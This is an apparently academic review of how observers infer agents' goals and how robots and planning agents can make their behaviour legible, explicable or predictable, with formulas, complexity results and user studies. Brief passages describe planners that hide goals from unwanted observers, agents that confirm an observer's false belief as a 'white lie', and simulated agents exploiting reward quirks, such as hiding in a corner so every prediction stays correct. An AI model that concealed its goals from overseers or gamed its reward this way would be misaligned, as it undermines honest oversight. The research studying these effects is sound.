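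In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had 222 people play a treasure hunt instead of asking them for judgments. In the game, only one of several wizards of each colour holds the amulet a player needs. A second player knows which wizard that is but may want a different treasure. At each step, the participant can pay to move, or pay less to watch the other player move. Watching is worthwhile only if the participant can tell from a few steps where the other player is going and whether that is useful to know.

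Ying and colleagues' model infers the other player's goal with a softmax policy and stops watching when watching further is no longer worthwhile. Across maps, the number of steps it watched correlated at 0.83 with the number people watched. On one map, people watched for 2.9 steps on average and the model for about 3. When the researchers added two more wizards, both people and the model watched for 7 steps. Models that ignored the other player's goal, or always watched to the end, fitted people's behaviour poorly. Overall, people watched slightly longer than the model. The researchers suggest that people were allowing for the chance that the other player's last step was a mistake.

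### Mistakes that a softmax does not produce

People also expect mistakes other than the slips a softmax policy allows for. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed 18 people a game like the one with the treasure hunter and her key. The actor needs more keys to reach a red gem but locks itself out by spending its only key on the first door. As soon as the door opened, people were confident that the actor wanted the red gem, even though they could see that it would never get there. The softmax model instead lowers the probability of the red gem at that point and raises that of a yellow gem, the only one the actor can still reach without a key.

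A second experiment, with 27 people, used the game in which an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. In one scene, the actor spells *paer*. People recognise this as a misspelling of *pear*, but the softmax model assigns a higher probability to *reap* because the actor could turn *paer* into *reap* in fewer moves.

Alanqary and colleagues extended the limited-search model described earlier so that the actor can also confuse its goal with a similar one and occasionally take an unplanned action. The extended model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgments in the first game and 0.86 in the second, and it had the highest overall correlation in both. The model still uses inverse planning, but it replaces the softmax policy with a less perfect planner.

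The softmax model still matched people slightly better than the extended model when the actor in the first game only took a few false steps. In the second game, it also did well when the actor planned badly but had to undo only one or two moves, probably because a short detour looks much the same whether it comes from a slip or from poor planning. The two models diverge when a mistake is irreversible or when the actor pursues a garbled version of its goal.

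Alanqary and colleagues also asked people whether the actor had made a mistake. People noticed 81% of the mistakes in the first game and 70% in the second, and never reported one that wasn't there. In the second game, they correctly identified slips in carrying out an action only 20% of the time but could still infer the goal, which suggests that people can allow for an error without being able to say what it was.

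## How can an agent act so that its goal is easy to read?

The methods described so far assume that the actor doesn't know or care that someone is watching, which researchers call the keyhole assumption. An actor that does care can choose between equally good actions based on what an observer would infer from each. Behaviour is legible if an observer can infer the actor's goal from it quickly and confidently. On the grid with goals A and B, an actor going to A can start north or east without lengthening its route, but only starting north is evidence for A.

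### Legible motion

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, studied how a robot arm should reach for one of two objects that stand close together. They assume that the observer uses a softmax over trajectories, in which a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost. The likelihood of the part seen so far is then the share of the probability, among all paths to the goal, that belongs to paths beginning this way. They approximate this share by considering only the cheapest way to finish the path and the cheapest path overall:

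P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − c_G(Q)) / exp(−c_G(S))

Here C is the cost of the path so far, c_G(Q) is the lowest cost of reaching goal G from the present position Q, and c_G(S) is the lowest cost from the start S. The fraction is 1 if the actor is still on a lowest-cost route to G, and shrinks as the actor wastes more effort.

An agent can often make its goal clearer by taking a less efficient route. Suppose a robot is heading for one of two doors. Both are four metres ahead, one a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right, and the cost is the distance in metres. If the robot aims straight at the right-hand door, it is 25 cm to the right after advancing one metre, and the formula gives that door a probability of 0.54. If it veers a full metre to the right while advancing that metre, the probability is 0.65. The probability is higher because the veer makes the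 route to the right-hand door only 7% longer, but would make a route to the left-hand door 22% longer.

Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal over time:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) = T − t, for a path that lasts until T, makes early moments count for more. The program starts with the most efficient path and adjusts it repeatedly to raise the score, so the path gradually bends away from the wrong goal. Animators use exaggeration like this on purpose, but here it results from maximising the score. The path has to bend more when the goals are closer together. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because a bend to either side would suggest a different goal.

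In their main example, Dragan and Srinivasa use a cost that depends on squared speed, and the legibility score keeps rising however far the path swings out. A person who saw a path that swung out too far might decide that the robot was broken or going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the path's cost and maximise legibility within that limit.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online for their first study. Some of these people watched a video in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for an object, and stopped the video as soon as they knew which object it was. They scored nothing for a wrong answer, and a correct answer scored more the earlier they gave it. The average score was 6.75 for exaggerated paths and 5.73 for direct ones, while random guessing would have given 2.5. The type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores,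 and the advantage was weaker when the actor was human. Choosing the right cost function is difficult. When the researchers asked five other people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, each described a different movement.

The second study used the dot to test the limit on cost, with answers from 297 people. Legibility rose as the limit increased from its minimum, which allows only the direct path, to 40, but did not improve further between 40 and 320. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more accurate and more confident with a limit of 40 than with the direct path or a limit of 320. With a limit of 320, they were also more inclined to think the dot was going to neither goal, a possibility the formula leaves out.

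### Adding the observer to the planning problem

Many tasks consist of separate decisions with uncertain results instead of one smooth movement. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, therefore defined the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP), in which the actor's reward can depend on what an observer is assumed to believe about it. An OAMDP has eight components:

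| Component | Meaning | In the two-goal grid |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | The 49 squares |
| A | The actions | North, south, east and west |
| T | The probability that an action leads from one state to another | Every move succeeds |
| γ | The discount factor | 1 |
| ι | The initial state | (0, 0) |
| Θ | The actor's possible types, such as goals, intentions or abilities | Goal A and goal B |
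| B | A rule that turns the history of states and actions into the observer's belief about the type | The BST update with β = 1 and equal priors |
| R | The reward for taking an action in a state, given the observer's belief | Higher the closer the belief is to certainty about A |

An agent's type can describe its awareness or abilities as well as its destination. In one example, the observer is a pedestrian at a crosswalk who wonders whether an approaching self-driving car is aware of her. The most legible policy for an aware car is to brake immediately until it stops. In another example, a robot shows that it can handle an awkwardly shaped block by picking it up and putting it down again.

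The rule B can be any function of the history. If it is the BST update, the actor can calculate what the observer would believe after any sequence of actions and look for the policy that gives the highest expected total of R. The softmax describes only how the observer expects the actor to behave, so the actor can follow this policy exactly. The model assumes that the observer doesn't suspect the actor of choosing actions to influence her.

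Miura and Zilberstein usually reward legibility with the negative Euclidean distance between the observer's belief and the ideal belief, which gives the true goal a probability of 1. With two goals, if the true goal is A and the observer gives it a probability of p, the distance is √2 × (1 − p). The table applies this reward after each of the four moves on two of the shortest paths to A and adds up the scores for each path.

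| Path | Belief in A after each move | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| North, north, east, east | 0.881, 0.982, 0.989, 0.993 | −0.22 |
| East, east, north, north | 0.500, 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | −1.61 |

The two uninformative moves at the start of the second path account for 1.41 of the 1.61 points it loses. Early evidence helps more, even though the score gives early moves no extra weight, because it also improves the observer's belief at every later step. Both paths take four moves, so the actor can make its goal clear here without taking extra moves.

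### When legibility costs extra steps

On the grid, one of the shortest paths to A differs from every shortest path to B at the first move, so an actor heading for A can make its goal easier to read without taking a longer path. An actor has to give up some efficiency to be legible when every efficient plan for its goal starts the same way as an efficient plan for another goal.

*Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020) gives an example with lettered blocks. The actor wants to build a tower that spells ARMS, but the observer thinks the tower may spell RAMS. At first, S is on top of M, and A and R are on the table. Picking up a block always works, but putting one down fails one time in ten, and the block then falls on the table.

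If no block falls, the shortest plan for either word takes eight actions. The first four are the same for both: take S off M, put it on the table, pick up M and put it on S. The observer therefore learns nothing about which word is the goal until the actor picks up R or A.

The most legible policy instead starts by putting R on top of A. This wastes two actions, because the actor still needs eight more to spell ARMS. But spelling RAMS would now take ten more, because the actor would have to put R aside before moving A. If we ignore falls and set β = 1, the BST update gives ARMS a probability of 0.81 after the second action. On the shortest plan, the probability would still be 0.5 after the fourth action.

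A policy that maximises legibility alone can be arbitrarily bad at the task itself. In another of their examples, a driver wants to show that she will not yield to a car waiting to turn across her path, so she speeds up before the intersection. If legibility is all that counts, she may keep going even when the car in front of her slows down. Miura and Zilberstein prevent this by allowing an action in state s only if

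V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ δ

where V* and Q* are the optimal values for the task and δ is the most the actor may lose at each step. With δ = 0, the actor on the grid can still take the legible path to A, but the actor with the blocks must start by taking S off M. It needs a δ of at least 2 to pick up R first. Because the limit applies to each step separately, the losses can add up over a long task.

### Why planning for an observer is hard

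Value iteration stores one value for each state, which works if the future rewards available from a state don't depend on how the actor got there. In an OAMDP, those rewards do depend on the actor's path. Suppose the actor on the grid is at the start and about to go north. If it has just returned there after going north twice and south twice, the observer gives A a probability of 0.618 instead of 0.5, so the same move leads to a different belief and a different reward.

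The planner can treat the observer's belief as part of the state, as Miura and Zilberstein did in 2020, but then the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Standard methods for partially observable MDPs don't solve the problem, because they deal with the actor's uncertainty rather than the observer's. Most of them also require the reward to be a linear function of the belief, and a Euclidean distance isn't linear.

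Miura and Zilberstein proved that, when the observer updates her belief by a Bayesian rule, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy reaches a given total reward within a given number of steps. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case.

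The proof of hardness uses the observer's belief as a memory. It starts with a logical formula in which the actor sets some variables to true or false and chance sets the others. Whenever a variable is set to false, the observer's belief in a matching type falls to zero, so her final belief records every setting. The reward is 1 if these settings make the formula true. Deciding whether the actor can guarantee this reward therefore solves a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete. The actor's problem remains NP-hard even if nothing happens by chance and the actor must always take the same action in the same state.

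These results still compare well with those for the more general approach, in which the actor and the observer each plan while modelling the other. An OAMDP is simpler because the observer only watches, the actor knows how the observer reasons, and both see the whole state.

In the experiments, an exact search through possible histories failed to solve some of the maze and car problems within an hour and 2 GB of memory. But a method that samples possible futures at random found more interpretable behaviour than the ordinary optimal policy in every problem except one, where the ordinary policy was already the best.

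Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024) developed two approximations with theoretical guarantees in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*. The first, Grid-VI, divides the space of possible beliefs into a regular grid and runs value iteration over combinations of states and grid points. If we round probabilities to the nearest tenth, two goals give 11 possible beliefs, or 539 combinations with the 49 squares of our example. Six goals give 3,003 beliefs and about 147,000 combinations. The second, Grid-RTDP, updates only the states that look promising, which saves computation. When stopped early, it performed about as well as an existing method that has no guarantees.

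### Simpler ways to plan legible behaviour

The difficulty disappears if the reward for an action doesn't depend on what happened before it. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, use a reward of this kind in what they call a policy legible MDP (PoL-MDP). For an actor with goal g, it is

r(s, a) = exp(βQ_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ_g′(s, a)), summed over the possible goals g′

An ordinary MDP solver can then find the legible policy. But this reward compares the Q-values of one action across goals and ignores the other available actions, so it differs from the observer's belief under the BST update and depends on how far away each goal is. When the woman is at position 4 on the street between her home and her office, a step east has a Q-value of −6 for either destination, so its reward is 0.5 if she is going to the office. With equal priors and β = 1, the BST update would give the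 office a probability of 0.881 after that step. She would still prefer east, since a step west has a reward of only 0.018.

Faria and colleagues compared PoL-MDPs with the legible MDPs of Miura and Zilberstein in mazes with up to 5,625 states and ten goals, with a two-hour limit per problem. PoL-MDPs solved every problem in time. Legible MDPs failed on 4–13% of problems in mazes with at most 100 states, and on 40–60% in most of the larger ones. When the number of goals varied, each method did slightly better on its own measure of legibility, but the differences were not significant.

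They then showed 150 people videos of a robot moving through a maze with six coloured areas. Each person watched ten videos, stopped each one when they thought they knew the robot's destination, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Result | Legible policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 70% |
| Average time | 15.67 seconds | 18.22 seconds |
| Average confidence | 6.08 | 5.78 |

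The difference in accuracy is the clearest result. The times are harder to interpret because Faria and colleagues counted a wrong answer as taking the full length of the video, so people who made fewer mistakes also appeared faster. The robot may be able to gain part of the benefit without acting less efficiently. In Faria and colleagues' example maze, one optimal path to goal B runs through goal A, while the legible path avoids A and is just as short. They report that a user study in *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) also found that legible MDPs conveyed an actor's goal better than optimal policies did.

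Another approach, used in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026), is to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal with an ordinary planner, then choose the most legible. After each step of each plan, a goal recogniser based on plan costs, like those described earlier, estimates how probable each goal is. The program averages the resulting legibility scores over the plan's steps, subtracts a penalty for length and picks the plan with the highest total.

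They tested this on nine kinds of task, with ten problems each and four possible goals per problem. The table gives the legibility and length of the chosen plans when the observer sees every action. Both values are relative to an optimal plan, which is set to 1.

| Task | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
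| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With no penalty, the program sometimes chose plans that looped, because in some tasks repeating a loop can raise the score without limit. A person who watched a robot stack and unstack the same blocks would hardly find its goal clearer. With a penalty ten times the small one, the chosen plans were almost the same as the optimal ones. Persiani and Hellström measured legibility only with their own goal recogniser and leave tests with people to future work.

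### Observers with a limited view

A movement can reveal an agent's goal only to an observer who sees it. Lepers and colleagues extend OAMDPs to observers who see only part of what happens. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022) study the same problem for a robot waiter that approaches one of two restaurant tables. They multiply the probability of the true goal at each moment by how visible the robot is to a particular diner. Visibility is 1 in the centre of the diner's view and falls steadily to 0 at 60 degrees to either side. They also calculate the probability from the robot's current position alone, since the diner may not have seen how it got there.

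Their study used videos filmed from five seats around one table, each facing a different way. As the robot moved, 300 people used a slider to show which table they thought it was approaching. The diner with the worst view could see the robot 25% of the time when it took the ordinary legible path to her table, and 43% of the time when it took the path designed for her.

The paths designed for each seat helped where the view was poor. People in the two seats with the worst views were right about which table the robot was going to for a longer stretch at the end of the path, and so were people in the middle seat when the robot came to their own table. The paths did not help people in the two seats with the widest views when the robot was coming to them. When the robot went to the other table, people tended to do worse on a path designed for another seat than on the one designed for their own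 seat.

Some of the new paths also caused more confusion. When the robot came to their table, people in the two worst seats became unsure again an average of 0.59 and 0.81 times per path, compared with 0.34 and 0.38 on the ordinary legible path. Taylor and colleagues think a sharp turn was responsible. The robot seemed about to pass the table, even though that table was the more efficient destination from every point on the path.

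Participants' explanations suggest that people may judge a moving robot's goal more by its heading than by the efficiency of its route. When asked how they had decided, 158 participants mentioned the direction of movement and 63 mentioned the robot's distance from the tables. These are self-reports, but if they are accurate, a planner that measures legibility by efficiency alone models the observer incorrectly. When asked how they would make their own path clear as a waiter, 88 participants said they would walk straight to the table, and 156 said they would use eye contact or gaze.

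A planner can include signals like these as additional actions. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein (2024) let the actor influence the observer's belief through both explicit messages and its behaviour. Finding the best combination is again intractable in the worst case, so they separate task actions from messages during planning.

When several people are watching, the clearest path for one may confuse another. Taylor and colleagues point out that adding up everyone's scores can neglect the people with the poorest views, while giving those people priority can make the path worse for everyone else.

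Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, give each observer a visible region and a weight, and score the path separately on the part that each observer can see. They use negative weights to reward hiding the goal from observers who should not learn it. In a test with one friendly observer, the ordinary legible path bent out of her sight and scored 0.333, compared with 0.440 for a straight line and 0.452 for their planner's path. In another test, a friendly observer's region lay entirely inside that of an observer with a small negative weight. The planner's compromise gave the friendly observer a score of 0.390, compared with 0.431 for a straight line.

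The planner assumes that the observers stay still and that what each one can see is known. Its paths became more extreme the longer the program optimised them, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's version without a cost limit. Yammanuru and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, using the planner's own formula for the observer's inferences.

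## How can an agent behave as the observer expects?

A pedestrian avoiding a robot needs to know where it will be a second from now, and its destination only partly determines that. After one step north on the grid, the observer is fairly sure that the goal is A, but her best guess about the next move has a probability of only 0.440, because north and east both lead to A without a wasted step. Conversely, if a long corridor is the only way to reach either of two doors, anyone can guess the robot's next twenty steps without knowing which door it is heading for.

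Researchers distinguish legibility from explicability and predictability. Behaviour is explicable if it fits what the observer expects of a purposeful actor, and predictable if the observer can easily guess what the agent will do next. Drawing on earlier work, Lepers, Thomas and colleagues note in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (2024) that an explicable plan can be unpredictable when several plans would look equally sensible, and that a legible agent reveals its goal but not necessarily how it will get there.

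### Not looking random

Miura and Zilberstein express explicability as an observer-aware MDP in which the observer's list of possible actors includes one that moves at random. At each step, the agent's reward is minus the probability that the observer gives to this random actor. A high probability means that she can't find a purpose in the agent's behaviour.

On the grid, suppose the observer starts by giving the random actor a probability of 0.1 and each goal 0.45, with β = 1.

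| Moves so far | Goal A | Goal B | Random actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, north | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.066 |
| North, north, east | 0.965 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| North, north, north | 0.835 | 0.009 | 0.155 |
| East, east | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.035 |

The third move north is wasted because the agent is already level with A. An observer who considers only the two goals still gives A a probability of 0.989, whether the agent's third move is north or east. Once she also considers the random actor, the wasted move counts against A, because a random actor is much more likely to make it than an agent pursuing either goal.

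The last row shows that the two properties can conflict even among shortest paths. East-east looks less random than north-north because it suits both goals, so an agent that optimizes only for explicability would choose it. But the observer then can't tell which goal the agent has.

Miura and Zilberstein show the effect on a longer detour in a maze. An agent heading for A can signal that it is not going to B by first stepping south, since the probability of that step is about 0.08 if its goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. But an actor choosing uniformly among the nine available actions would step south with a probability of 0.11, so the step is even stronger evidence that the agent is acting at random. The agent takes a smaller detour when its reward combines legibility with explicability. Such a reward similarly gives a robot less reason to keep picking up an awkward block to show that it can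 handle it.

Persiani and Hellström say that some balance between legibility and plan cost is almost always necessary. The limits and penalties described earlier restrict cost directly, however the observer interprets the behaviour. Explicability restricts a detour only to the extent that the detour looks aimless to her, so its effect depends on how likely she initially thinks aimless behaviour is. If she starts by giving the random actor a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the third move north lowers the probability of A only from 0.976 to 0.973.

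On its own, explicability may ask for nothing unusual. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, the ordinary optimal policy was already the most explicable one.

### Betting on the next step

Miura and Zilberstein discuss two older ways to define predictability. One scores a path by its total reward. The most predictable agent is then an optimal one, which has no reason to prefer any of the six shortest routes to A. The other scores the probability of the rest of the plan once the observer has seen the first few actions. This distinguishes between the routes, because there is only one shortest way to finish after north-north but two after north-east. However, an observer-aware MDP would need a separate type for every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

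Lepers and colleagues instead define predictability one step at a time. The observer knows the goal, works out how an agent would best reach it, and bets on the likeliest next step. If k steps tie for likeliest, she picks one of them at random:

bet(x | s) = 1/k if x is one of the k likeliest next steps from state s, and 0 otherwise

reward = bet(x | s) − 1

For action predictability, x is the agent's next action, and for state predictability it is the next state. Without discounting, the agent's expected total reward is minus the observer's expected number of wrong guesses. A softmax ranks actions in the same order at every positive β, so the observer's guesses about actions don't depend on β.

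Suppose an agent has to cross an empty room to an exit ten steps north and two steps east. While it still has to go both ways, north and east are equally good, so the observer guesses its next step wrong half the time. Going north first and going east first both take twelve steps. If the agent goes north first, the observer has to make ten such guesses and can expect five errors. If it goes east first, the observer makes only two and can expect one error, because after that only north makes sense. In the simulations of Lepers and colleagues, predictable agents crossed rooms this second way, heading for the nearest wall that led to the exit and following it.

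A predictable agent may also take a longer route. If it turns away from every route that the observer considers best, the observer is certain to make one error, so the detour reduces the expected number of errors only if it avoids more than two of these 50-50 guesses. Several of the simulated agents took a long detour through a narrow corridor to avoid crossing open rooms. In another task, an agent had to carry water to fires repeatedly, and under the predictable policy it sometimes went to a more distant water source instead of the nearest one.

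The two versions of predictability can also lead to different choices. In one maze, two corridors lead to the goal and take the same time on average, but one has slippery squares on which the agent may slide two squares instead of one. An agent that plans to make its actions predictable has no preference, since the observer knows which way it will go in either corridor. If it plans instead to make its position predictable, it takes the dry corridor, even though the observer expects a different first move.

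This planning problem is much easier than the one for legibility. The observer already knows the goal, so her bet depends only on the agent's current state, not on how it got there. The reward is then an ordinary function of state and action. A planner uses value iteration to solve one MDP for the observer's bets and a second for the agent's best response to them. For observer-aware MDPs in general, Miura and colleagues had to develop the approximations described earlier.

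An agent rewarded for being easy to predict might never finish its task. Lepers and colleagues prove that this can't happen with action predictability if the observer's model of the task is well behaved. To avoid the goal for ever, the agent would have to keep rejecting an action that the observer considers at least as good as any other, and her prediction errors would add up without limit. Lepers and colleagues at first claimed the same guarantee for state predictability, but later acknowledged that it can fail. For example, suppose the best action on a muddy square works 40% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The observer predicts that the agent will stay on the square, so she makes no errors if it stays there for ever.

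### Seventeen people and seven mazes

Lepers and colleagues tested their definition on 17 people, who watched an agent move through seven mazes and pressed an arrow key before each move to guess its direction. Everyone saw three policies in turn. The first chose at random among the optimal moves. The second also made only optimal moves, but broke ties by a fixed order of preference, such as up before left. The third was the predictable policy. The table shows the total errors across all seven mazes, which together take about 200 moves.

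| Policy | Errors forecast by the formula | Errors people made | Average time per guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among optimal moves | 28.5 | 32.4 | 612 ms |
| Fixed preference | 24.0 | 17.8 | 482 ms |
| Predictable policy | 13.8 | 10.8 | 420 ms |

People made a third as many errors with the predictable policy as with the random choice, and its routes were only 2% longer. The formula ranked the three policies correctly, but its prediction was least accurate for the fixed preference, where people made about a quarter fewer errors than predicted.

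Lepers and colleagues explain that people quickly learned the agent's habit. The formula treats every tie as a fresh guess, however often the agent has broken ties the same way. If an agent that prefers north crosses the room described above, the formula predicts five errors, but a person who sees it go north twice will probably expect it to keep going north. The researchers drew one of four orders of preference at random before each maze, so people could not rely on what they had learned in the last one. People may instead have expected the agent to keep going straight, which would produce many of the same guesses.

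The predictable policy did better overall than the fixed preference because of the largest maze, which has many small rooms. People made 10.7 errors there with the fixed preference and 2.8 with the predictable policy, close to the forecasts of 10.3 and 2.7. Lepers and colleagues report that knowing the agent's habit helps people in large rooms but does little for them in a complex maze with many small ones. In the five simplest mazes together, people did slightly better with the fixed preference, making 4.6 errors against 6.2, although the formula had forecast 10.8 and 9.5 respectively. With so few participants, the difference in these five mazes may be due to chance.

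The planner in this study therefore had the wrong model of its observer. It did not account for the observer learning the agent's habits, so it missed an easy way to be predictable, which is to break every tie in the same way. But the predictions of an observer who learns depend on what she has seen the agent do before. The agent's reward then depends on its history again, so the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP.

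Remarks from some participants suggest that they also differed from the formula by planning several key presses ahead. When the agent did something unexpected, they therefore made two or three errors in a row, even where they could have chosen the right key. This may be why participants did worse than forecast with the random policy. Many also found the predictable policy's first move surprising, especially in the largest maze, where it starts on a longer route, but they still guessed better with it afterwards.

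Most people noticed no major difference between the predictable policy and the fixed preference. Of the 16 who gave a complete ranking, nine found the predictable policy easiest to anticipate, seven chose the fixed preference and none chose the random one.

### Observers who see only part of the scene

The people in this study could see the whole maze. Lepers and colleagues (2025) let the observer's view be partial or unreliable, in a model called a PO-OAMDP. They add a set of possible observations and the probability of each one after each change of state. The observer keeps track of the agent with the hidden-state filter described earlier. The agent knows the full state and what the observer has seen. Knowing what the observer has seen is most realistic when visibility follows fixed rules, such as walls blocking the observer's view.

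PO-OAMDPs also replace the agent's fixed type with a target variable that can change at every step. The target may be the agent's goal, next action or next state, so the same framework covers legibility and both kinds of predictability. It also covers explicability and can represent an agent that changes its goal partway. Any OAMDP whose observer uses the BST update is a special case of a PO-OAMDP, with the type as a hidden part of the state.

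The shortcut for planning predictable behaviour doesn't work here, because the observer's guess depends on when and where she last saw the agent. The planner has to work with state-belief pairs, and in the worst case the problem is as hard as planning for legibility. Lepers and colleagues use a method that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each pair it visits, and simulates paths until the bounds for the starting pair are close together.

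The resulting agents use their absence from visible squares as evidence of their goal. In one small maze, an agent on its way to the left-hand goal avoids a visible square that an agent going to the middle goal would probably cross. When the observer doesn't see it there, she lowers the probability of the middle goal. In another maze, the agent takes the shorter path if the observer always notices it on visible squares, but a longer path with more visible squares if she notices it only half the time.

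With three possible goals, an agent that aims for explicability instead crosses the visible row at a square that suits all of them. A random walker would be unlikely to get there so quickly, and the observer soon stops suspecting that the agent is moving randomly, but she learns little about its goal.

Some of the behaviour would look strange to a person. One legible agent returned to the same visible square several times before taking a long hidden path, because each appearance made the observer more certain of its goal. An agent trying to make its position predictable stepped back at one point, because the observer's softmax model allowed for an occasional mistaken step backwards.

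Action predictability can also fail when the observer can't see the agent. In one maze, the agent went into a hidden corner and never reached its goal. The observer thought it was somewhere else and kept predicting that it would move down. The agent kept choosing "down", so every prediction was correct. Adding a small penalty for every step fixes this, because an endless path then has an infinite total penalty.

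### One list of hypotheses for all three properties

In both frameworks, the designer chooses a reward for each property separately. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) derives all three properties from one observer. She has a list of models that the agent might be following, which can differ in goals, abilities or costs, plus an entry for "none of these". This entry gives every possible behaviour the same small likelihood, as the random actor does, but Sreedharan and colleagues interpret it as her realisation that she may be wrong about the agent.

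A plan is explicable if it keeps the observer's probability of "none of these" low. It is legible if it leads her to assign a high probability to the true value of whatever the agent wants to convey, such as its goal. It is predictable if she can guess the rest of the plan from its beginning, averaging over the models on her list.

Sreedharan and colleagues define predictability differently from Lepers and colleagues. In the corridor that leads to two doors, Lepers and colleagues' observer already knows which door the agent wants and guesses every step correctly. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the observer doesn't know the agent's goal, so she can't predict the end of the plan even if the next twenty steps are obvious.

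Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the conflicts with an office robot that can move only down, left or right and can't revisit a square. The observer thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail, and it is in fact delivering coffee. They compare the openings of four paths:

| Opening of the path | Explicable | Legible | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient for both deliveries | Yes | No | Not the best |
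| Efficient for coffee only | Yes | Yes | Not the best |
| Equally poor for both, with only one way to continue | No | No | Yes |
| Very poor for coffee, impossible for mail | No | Only if the observer never doubts her list | Not the best |

The last path shows why the observer's list needs the entry "none of these". Earlier definitions of legibility in effect give that entry a probability of zero, so the observer must conclude that the robot is delivering coffee, however absurd its route, because mail is impossible. If she can doubt her list, the absurd route mostly makes her think that she has misunderstood the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible. The third move north on the grid was a mild case, because it raised the probability of the random actor and lowered that of A.

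Their definition also makes explicability depend on what else the agent could have done. With β = 1 and a softmax over whole paths, a route that costs one unit more than the best has a probability of 0.27 if there is one better route, but 0.08 if there are four better routes, all equally good. Sreedharan and colleagues find this reasonable, because in the second case the agent has passed up more good options. But if the four routes are near-duplicates, like the neighbouring paths round the lake, the agent has passed up hardly more than if there were only one.

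Explicability can also require an agent to mislead. If the agent's true model isn't among those the observer considers, acting as she expects confirms a false belief. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie, since the aim is only to make the interaction easier. In a more honest version, which they call a lie by omission, the agent considers only plans that are optimal for its real task and picks the one that best fits her expectations.

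These definitions cover a single encounter. Legibility and predictability can be extended by letting the observer carry her beliefs over to the next encounter, but explicability is harder to extend. Someone who has seen the office robot take an odd route once will probably be less surprised the second time, because she has thought of a reason for it. That reason is a new model on her list, and the framework doesn't describe how she comes up with it.

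## How can people and machines communicate through such inferences?

The legible and predictable agents described earlier plan for an observer who still makes the keyhole assumption, that the actor doesn't know or care that she is watching. But people often realise that the actor does know and care. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, describe a father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes. When people demonstrate this, they slow down, exaggerate their movements and repeat the important ones. This is an inefficient way to tie a shoe, but the daughter infers that the slow parts are the ones her father wants her to learn, not that he is clumsy.

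### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a small example in which each side's assumptions matter. A robot knows that it may travel on pavement and is trying to learn whether it may also cross the grass. It watches a person who knows the answer walk to a goal by one of two equally good routes, one over grass and the other over pavement.

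Let d be the demonstration, meaning the person's whole path, and let g be the goal or other fact that the observer wants to learn. Each formula below builds on the one before:

Literal actor: P₀(d | g) = product of π_g(a | s) over the actions in d

Literal observer: L₀(g | d) ∝ P₀(d | g) P(g)

Teaching actor: P₁(d | g) ∝ L₀(g | d)^α

Pragmatic observer: L₁(g | d) ∝ P₁(d | g) P(g)

The first two formulas are the softmax policy and Bayes' rule, as before. Ho, Littman and colleagues proposed the third in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). In it, the actor prefers demonstrations that lead a literal observer to infer the true goal. When α is 0, the actor picks a demonstration at random, and when α is very large, it always picks the most informative one. The fourth formula describes an observer who expects to be taught.

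In the grass example, suppose that nobody makes mistakes and that the robot starts out undecided about whether the grass is open to walkers. If it is open, a literal person takes either route with probability 0.5. If it isn't, she takes the pavement. A literal observer who sees her on the pavement therefore gives open grass a probability of 1/3. A teacher who could walk on the grass would do so with probability 3/4 if α = 1, and always if α is very large. A pragmatic observer who sees a teacher on the pavement therefore lowers the probability of open grass to 1/5 if α = 1, and to 0 if α is very large. The pragmatic observer learns more from the same walk because a teacher would probably have used the grass if she could. Ho and colleagues compare this with language. A friend who says "I ate some of the pizza" implies that some is left, because otherwise she would have said "all".

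The recursion could continue, with an actor who plans for the pragmatic observer and so on, but according to Ho and colleagues such models get most of their predictive power from the first few layers. Miura and Zilberstein stop at an actor who plans for a literal observer, and leave open how much more recursion people use.

The third formula values only information. To make the actor care about its task as well, Milli and Dragan, following later work by Ho's group, add the observer's progress to the ordinary reward:

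r′ = r + κ × (belief in the truth after the action − belief in the truth before it)

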